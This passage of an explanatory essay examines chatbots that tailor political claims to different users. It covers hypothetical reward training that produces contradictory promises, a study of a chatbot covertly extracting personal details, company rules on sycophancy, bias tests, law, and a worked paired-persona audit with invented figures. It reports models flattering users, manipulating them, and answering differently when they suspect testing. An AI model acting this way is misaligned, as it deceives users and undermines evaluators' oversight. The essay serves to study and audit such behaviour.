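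A party that ran its own chatbot could instead reward it whenever a user said afterwards that they would vote for the party. If commuters said so more often after a promise to build the road, and conservationists after a promise to stop it, training would favour both promises. The party would end up with contradictory messages that no strategist had written or approved. If some users were more easily won over by argument than by agreement, the chatbot would learn to argue with them.

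An advertiser might want something different. A construction company that wants the motorway built would reward answers that made people support it, whoever they were. The chatbot might still choose different arguments for commuters and conservationists, but the reward would push it to favour the road with both. Its claims would contradict each other less often from user to user, but they would be slanted in the same direction for everyone, and someone who checked only for contradictions could mistake this for an improvement.

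None of these training experiments used votes or sales as the reward. The British study of conversational persuasion comes closest, because it trained open models to change people's minds.

An operator can also redirect a chatbot without retraining it, by giving it instructions that users don't see. Staab and colleagues simulated a chatbot that had an ordinary public task and a hidden task of finding out personal details. It steered the conversation with harmless-sounding questions and refined its guesses after each reply. A party's chatbot could use the same method to find out whether a user was a commuter before it said anything about the road.

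## Rules and tests for chatbots that answer different users differently

Companies that make chatbots have written the most detailed rules on how a chatbot may treat different users. These rules describe how a model should behave, which often differs from how it does behave, and a company can change them at any time. Laws address this kind of tailoring only indirectly, and developers' own tests mostly measure something else.

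### OpenAI's rules

OpenAI publishes the rules for its models in the Model Spec. Nobody outside OpenAI can override a "root" rule, while "user-level" rules are defaults that a developer or user can explicitly switch off. The October 2025 version banned targeted political manipulation at root level (OpenAI, 2025). ChatGPT could write a speech on why Candidate X was the best choice, because the speech was for a broad audience, but it could not write a letter to persuade 32-year-old Black men to support abortion bans.

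One example in that version is harder to judge. A 41-year-old man with two young daughters writes that he is thinking of voting for Candidate X and is especially interested in AI, and he asks the chatbot to change his mind. He is requesting the persuasion himself, so it isn't obvious who would be harmed. OpenAI objects that anyone could pretend to be him. If the chatbot wrote the argument, a campaign could get a message aimed at any kind of voter by posing as that voter.

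A flat refusal also breaks the rules because it is unhelpful. In the answer that OpenAI approves, the chatbot declines to engage in "tailored political persuasion", then offers information about AI policy, topics that might interest a parent of young daughters, and the general case that Candidate Y's supporters make against Candidate X.

The chatbot may therefore use what the man has said to choose topics, but not to shape the argument. This distinction is hard to apply, since picking the facts that matter most to a father is already part of persuading him. The rule also makes a persuader only slightly less effective, since a general argument did nearly as well as a personalised one in the British experiments.

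The ban covers content designed to manipulate people. When a chatbot tells commuters and conservationists what each group hopes to hear about the motorway, its answers may not be designed to manipulate anyone, so two user-level rules in the same version matter more here. Under the sycophancy rule, the facts in an answer should not depend on how the user phrases the question, and the chatbot should not change its stance "solely to agree with the user". Under the honesty rule, it should not withhold information that would materially change what the user believes. The motorway candidate broke the honesty standard when she told each group about only one of her two votes.

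On moral questions, the chatbot should generally describe the main views without taking a side. If a user insists on an answer, the chatbot in OpenAI's example flips an imaginary coin, which at least wouldn't favour the user's side. In Timoneda's audit, GPT-5.5 answered questions about abortion differently for strong liberals and strong conservatives, which seems to conflict with these rules.

Developers who build on OpenAI's models can switch the user-level rules off. In one example in the Model Spec, a developer has told a chatbot to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and OpenAI acknowledges that the user may not know this. OpenAI explains in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that only explicit instructions can change defaults such as truthfulness and objectivity, because this keeps the change "transparent and legible". The change is transparent to whoever gave the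 instruction, but if that was the developer, the user may not see it.

A party could in principle use this freedom to build a chatbot that argues for the motorway to every user. The root-level ban should rule out telling it to promise commuters the road and conservationists that the road won't be built. OpenAI's usage policies at the time also prohibited political campaigning with its models.

### What changed in October 2026

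OpenAI has since revised the Model Spec, most recently on 29 October 2026. That revision, announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, reorganised the document around five values, one of which is honesty and transparency. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the new text similar to the old one in philosophy and in practice.

According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI kept its "red-line principles", which are its most general commitments. One prohibits using its models for targeted manipulation or for "eroding participation in civic processes", which would cover the worst political uses even without a more specific rule. Another is that personalisation in ChatGPT should never override any rule above the weakest level. The 2025 rules on honesty and sycophancy stood above that level, so they did not allow ChatGPT to tell someone something different about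 traffic because it had a stored memory of their long commute.

In a new passage that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI warns against a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" and against one that privately decides what a person "really" wants. A chatbot that guesses a user's politics and answers accordingly could be doing both.

The largest addition to OpenAI's Model Spec for this topic is a section called "Consider context carefully". According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), it explains how conversations and memories should inform a model's understanding of what people want. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), the section says that the model should not use something it knows about a user "merely because it is available", should distinguish what the user has said from what it has inferred, and should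 not treat a one-off request as a lasting preference. A user who once asked for help arguing the conservative side in a school debate, or who asked about the "death tax", has not said that they are a conservative.

OpenAI also wants users never to have to wonder whether personalisation made their answer worse. If they ask how the model used their information, it should tell them fully and correctly. But Mowshowitz summarises the guidance as telling the model to work context in silently or naturally where it can, so a user who doesn't ask may never find out. The model may also be unable to give a correct account. In the experiments on Claude and on assistants that inferred a user's beliefs, the models' written reasoning often didn't mention that the user's identity had influenced the answer.

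### Anthropic's constitution

Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's Model Spec, which consists of rules of action. The constitution's honesty standard is stricter than OpenAI's in one relevant respect, because Claude should not deliberately create a false impression even through technically true statements or selective framing. The constitution also rules out white lies.

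Anthropic also wants people across the political spectrum to see Claude as fair. By default, Claude should give balanced information on contested questions, avoid loaded terms, and keep its opinions on divisive subjects to itself. Where the evidence is clear, it should say so plainly, even if that is unwelcome. Claude Opus 4.8 mostly met this standard in Timoneda's audit, but its reticence was uneven across users, and it took a position on abortion far more often with strong conservatives than with everyone else.

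### What developers test

Both companies published tests of political bias in autumn 2025. Anthropic gave Claude 1,350 pairs of requests, one taking a left-wing view of a subject and the other a right-wing view, and measured whether Claude helped equally well with both. The test varied the task but not the user. It could reward sycophancy, since a chatbot that enthusiastically agreed with both sides would look even-handed.

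OpenAI's test came closer to a paired-persona test. It included about 500 questions on 100 topics, with wordings from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. Among other things, it measured whether the model echoed and amplified the slant of the question. A slanted question gives the model a hint about the person asking, but a much weaker one than months of stored conversations.

OpenAI also tests whether its models follow the Model Spec. A second model, GPT-5 Thinking, grades one conversation at a time, scoring the answer from 1 to 7 for compliance. OpenAI converts the median of five such scores into a pass or a fail. Grading each conversation separately can catch a false statement, but it can't show that another user got a firmer answer to the same question, and both answers will pass if each is acceptable on its own.

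OpenAI's Model Spec contains a small version of the right test. In an example from its section on fairness, a user asks the model to mark a mathematical proof by a student called Mike, then the same proof by a student called Maria, and the two marks should be identical. OpenAI would only need to apply the same idea to voters.

### What the law covers

Since 2 February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if they materially distort people's behaviour and cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A chatbot that flatters a commuter's opinion of a motorway would probably not be banned, because its makers may not have intended to manipulate anyone and the harm to one person is small and hard to prove.

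The Act also classes AI systems as "high-risk" if their makers intend them to influence the outcome of an election or how people vote. The provider of a chatbot built to win votes for a party would therefore have to assess the risks, keep records and allow for human oversight. Under the original Act, these duties were to start on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest. A general-purpose chatbot is not intended to influence votes, so it falls outside this category even if millions of voters consult it. Regulation 2024/900, the EU's law on political advertising, probably doesn't cover its answers either.

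In December 2025, the Trump administration issued guidance on the language models that US federal agencies buy. It tells developers not to "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" into a model's answers unless the user has prompted those judgments or can readily see them. Andrew Hall, a political scientist who discusses the guidance in *Don't Let AI Choose Your Politics For You*, thinks it encourages models that infer what users want and serve them ideological content to match.

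The sentence he quotes permits that more than it encourages it, but it leaves a large gap. Sycophancy is usually a side effect of training, so nobody "intentionally" encoded it, and a developer could argue that a user who mentions being a conservative has prompted a conservative answer. A model could then meet the government's standard for neutrality while telling each side that it is right.

### A worked test

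Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a chatbot gives everyone the same answer to one factual question. She uses a question from Bisbee and colleagues, whether many illegal immigrants voted in the 2020 presidential election, because the correct answer is no for every user. She asks it 200 times as persona A, who distrusts American elections, and 200 times as persona B, who trusts them, always in a new conversation. Someone who can't see the persona then sorts the answers. The table shows invented results, with rates of plain denial similar to those that Bisbee and colleagues found for ChatGPT.

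| Answer | Persona A | Persona B |
|---|---|---|
| Plainly says no | 130 (65%) | 174 (87%) |
| Says no in softer terms, such as "no evidence of widespread fraud" | 62 | 25 |
| Gives no clear answer | 6 | 1 |
| Says yes | 2 | 0 |

The gap in plain denials is 22 percentage points. To see how much of it could be chance, she calculates the standard error:

√(0.65 × 0.35 / 200 + 0.87 × 0.13 / 200) ≈ 0.041

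The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 8 points, on either side of the gap, so it runs from about 14 to 30 points. Chance alone is a very poor explanation for this gap. With only 20 answers per persona, the interval would have run from about −4 to 48, so she could not have ruled out chance. Detecting smaller gaps takes far more answers. She would need roughly 800 per persona to have a four in five chance of detecting a difference between 87% and 82%.

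The interval covers only the chatbot's random variation on these exact prompts. Introducing persona A differently might produce a gap of 5 points or 40, and the next update might change the result again. She should therefore write several versions of each persona, repeat the test after updates, and also ask without any persona. If the chatbot plainly says no 86% of the time when given no persona, it is treating persona A unusually, and if it does so 65% of the time, it is treating persona B unusually.

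If a tester asks 20 questions and the chatbot treats everyone alike, she can still expect about one of the 20 differences in its answers to different users to look statistically significant by chance. She needs to allow for this when she interprets the results, and also publish the differences that were not significant.

The auditor's choice of what to count matters even more than the number of answers. If she counts every answer that says no, including the softer ones, the chatbot scores 96% with persona A and 99.5% with persona B, and the gap shrinks from 22 points to 3.5. A critic could quote the 22-point gap and a developer the 3.5-point gap, both from the same 400 answers. The auditor should define a failure before she sees the answers.

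### Which differences count as failures

A chatbot should not give everyone identical answers. A 12-year-old needs simpler words than a civil engineer, and someone who lives beside the marsh may want to know about noise. In the audit of advice to smokers, models named prescription medicines less often to 16-year-olds, and there is a good medical reason for part of that difference. Differences in reading level and relevance are failures only if they leave the user with a wrong idea or without information they need.

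One way to judge this is to swap the answers. If the conservationist reads the commuter's answer and finds it dull but accurate, the chatbot has chosen well what to tell each of them. If she finds a claim that conflicts with what the chatbot told her, at least one of the answers is wrong. At least one is also wrong if the answers express different levels of confidence that traffic will fall, because the evidence is the same for both readers. Swapping also reveals omissions that an auditor would miss by checking each answer only for false statements.

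The softer denials to persona A are harder to classify. Under OpenAI's 2025 rule on sycophancy, the chatbot may empathise with why someone holds a view, so an opening such as "many people worry about this" is acceptable if a clear no follows. But "no evidence of widespread fraud" is a weaker claim than a clear no. The softer version might still leave doubters better informed if a blunt no would make them stop reading. The auditor could test this by showing both versions to people who distrust elections and asking what they believe afterwards. Without such evidence, she has good reason to count the weaker claim as a failure.

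Questions of opinion have no correct answer to compare the chatbot's answers with, but a tester can still check whether it takes opposite sides with different people, or takes a side with one group and declines to with another. The exception is when a user explicitly asks for a conservative or a liberal argument, because that user knows the answer is slanted.

### Publishing the results

The simplest remedy would be for independent researchers to run such tests regularly and publish the results. Kulp (2025), in *MIT researchers studied 16 million election-related AI responses*, describes a precedent. During the 2024 presidential campaign, the MIT researchers put 12,000 questions to a dozen models almost every day from July to November. A single test in July would have been out of date by the autumn, because the answers changed during the campaign. After Kamala Harris replaced Joe Biden as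 the Democratic candidate, for example, the models associated Biden less with almost every trait except "incompetent". Chara Podimata, one of the researchers, wants a similar study at every American election, with election officials and political scientists helping to design the questions.

Developers could train their models to pass a published test, so auditors would have to keep some personas and questions secret. A model may also answer differently if it infers that the user is a researcher, as Törnberg and Schimmel's results suggest many do. Even a good test covers only the kinds of user its designers thought of. These are reasons to vary the test often and give the personas realistic histories, but they hardly justify withholding the results, because outsiders need them to compare what a chatbot tells different people.

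### Changing what users see

Sarah Cen, lead author of the MIT study, told Kulp that a chatbot could start with "a fairly generic answer" to a political question and become more specific as the conversation continues. She sees some value in slowing things down. If everyone got the same first answer, it would work a little like a speech at a public meeting, because commuters and conservationists could both check the chatbot's later claims against it.

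The user's next message would end that protection, though, since the chatbot could adapt to whatever they said. Even the first answer might not be general, because loaded terms in the question can change it. A general answer would also annoy some people. A farmer who asks how a subsidy reform would affect her dairy herd doesn't need a general introduction to farm policy. Cen's proposal is better suited to broad questions about which side is right than to practical ones.

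Hall would let users choose a political perspective openly instead of having the chatbot guess it. He built a rough prototype that first gives a neutral answer and then offers a menu of ideological ones. He also sketches three ways to put the idea into a real chatbot:

| Design | How it works | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Invitation | The chatbot answers, then offers an analysis from a stated point of view | Users may rarely accept |
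| Side by side | The chatbot shows answers from different viewpoints together | More to read, and someone has to pick the viewpoints |
| Choice in advance | The user picks a viewpoint before discussing politics | Cumbersome, and may create echo chambers |

Hall's main argument is that people's intentions are hard to infer. Someone who asks a political question may be undecided, angry or testing the chatbot, and a model that predicts what they want to hear will drift towards agreeing with them. His research with Sean Westwood and Justin Grimmer found that Democrats preferred left-leaning answers to right-leaning ones and Republicans the reverse, but that both liked neutral answers best. If that holds in ordinary use, many people wouldn't need the menu.

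A menu also creates a political problem, because someone must decide which viewpoints to include and write them without caricature. Hall suggests that political groups could help write them, or that anyone could offer one in a marketplace. The company would then have to rank the offers. Hall discloses consulting income from Meta, which has a commercial interest in how chatbots handle politics.

Open settings would make slanted opinions easier to recognise, and a user who has picked one viewpoint from a list at least knows that others exist. But the settings should not change factual claims. If the chatbot puts the road's effect on traffic at −10% under the conservative setting and +10% under the green one, both figures can't be right, even though the user chose the setting. The side-by-side design is better here because the user would see the conflict.

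A notice that the chatbot has personalised an answer would be easier to provide but would probably achieve little. Voters mostly overlooked labels on political ads, and ads matched to their audience kept most of their advantage even with a warning that people couldn't miss. Nearly every chatbot answer uses some context, so a notice might appear so often that people stopped reading it. A button showing what the chatbot would have answered without the user's stored information would be more useful, because the user could judge whether the difference mattered. However, it wouldn't show the effect of anything the chatbot had inferred from the wording of the question.

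### Opening the logs

Tests with invented users don't measure how often chatbots tailor their claims to real users. Researchers could find out from the companies' conversation logs, but those logs also contain what people have told a chatbot about their illnesses, marriages and votes. Removing names is not enough to protect these people, because models can infer personal details from the rest of the text.

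A company could test whether its model tailors political claims to users without handing over any conversations. It could take a random sample of political questions from users who agreed to take part and have the model answer each question repeatedly, with and without that user's memories. Software would count how often the claims changed. Outside researchers could write the definitions and check the code, and only the counts would leave the company. The researchers would have to trust the company to run the code on a fair sample, though a regulator with a right of inspection could reduce this problem. The volunteers may not be typical, since people who tell a chatbot their most private opinions are probably the least likely to agree.
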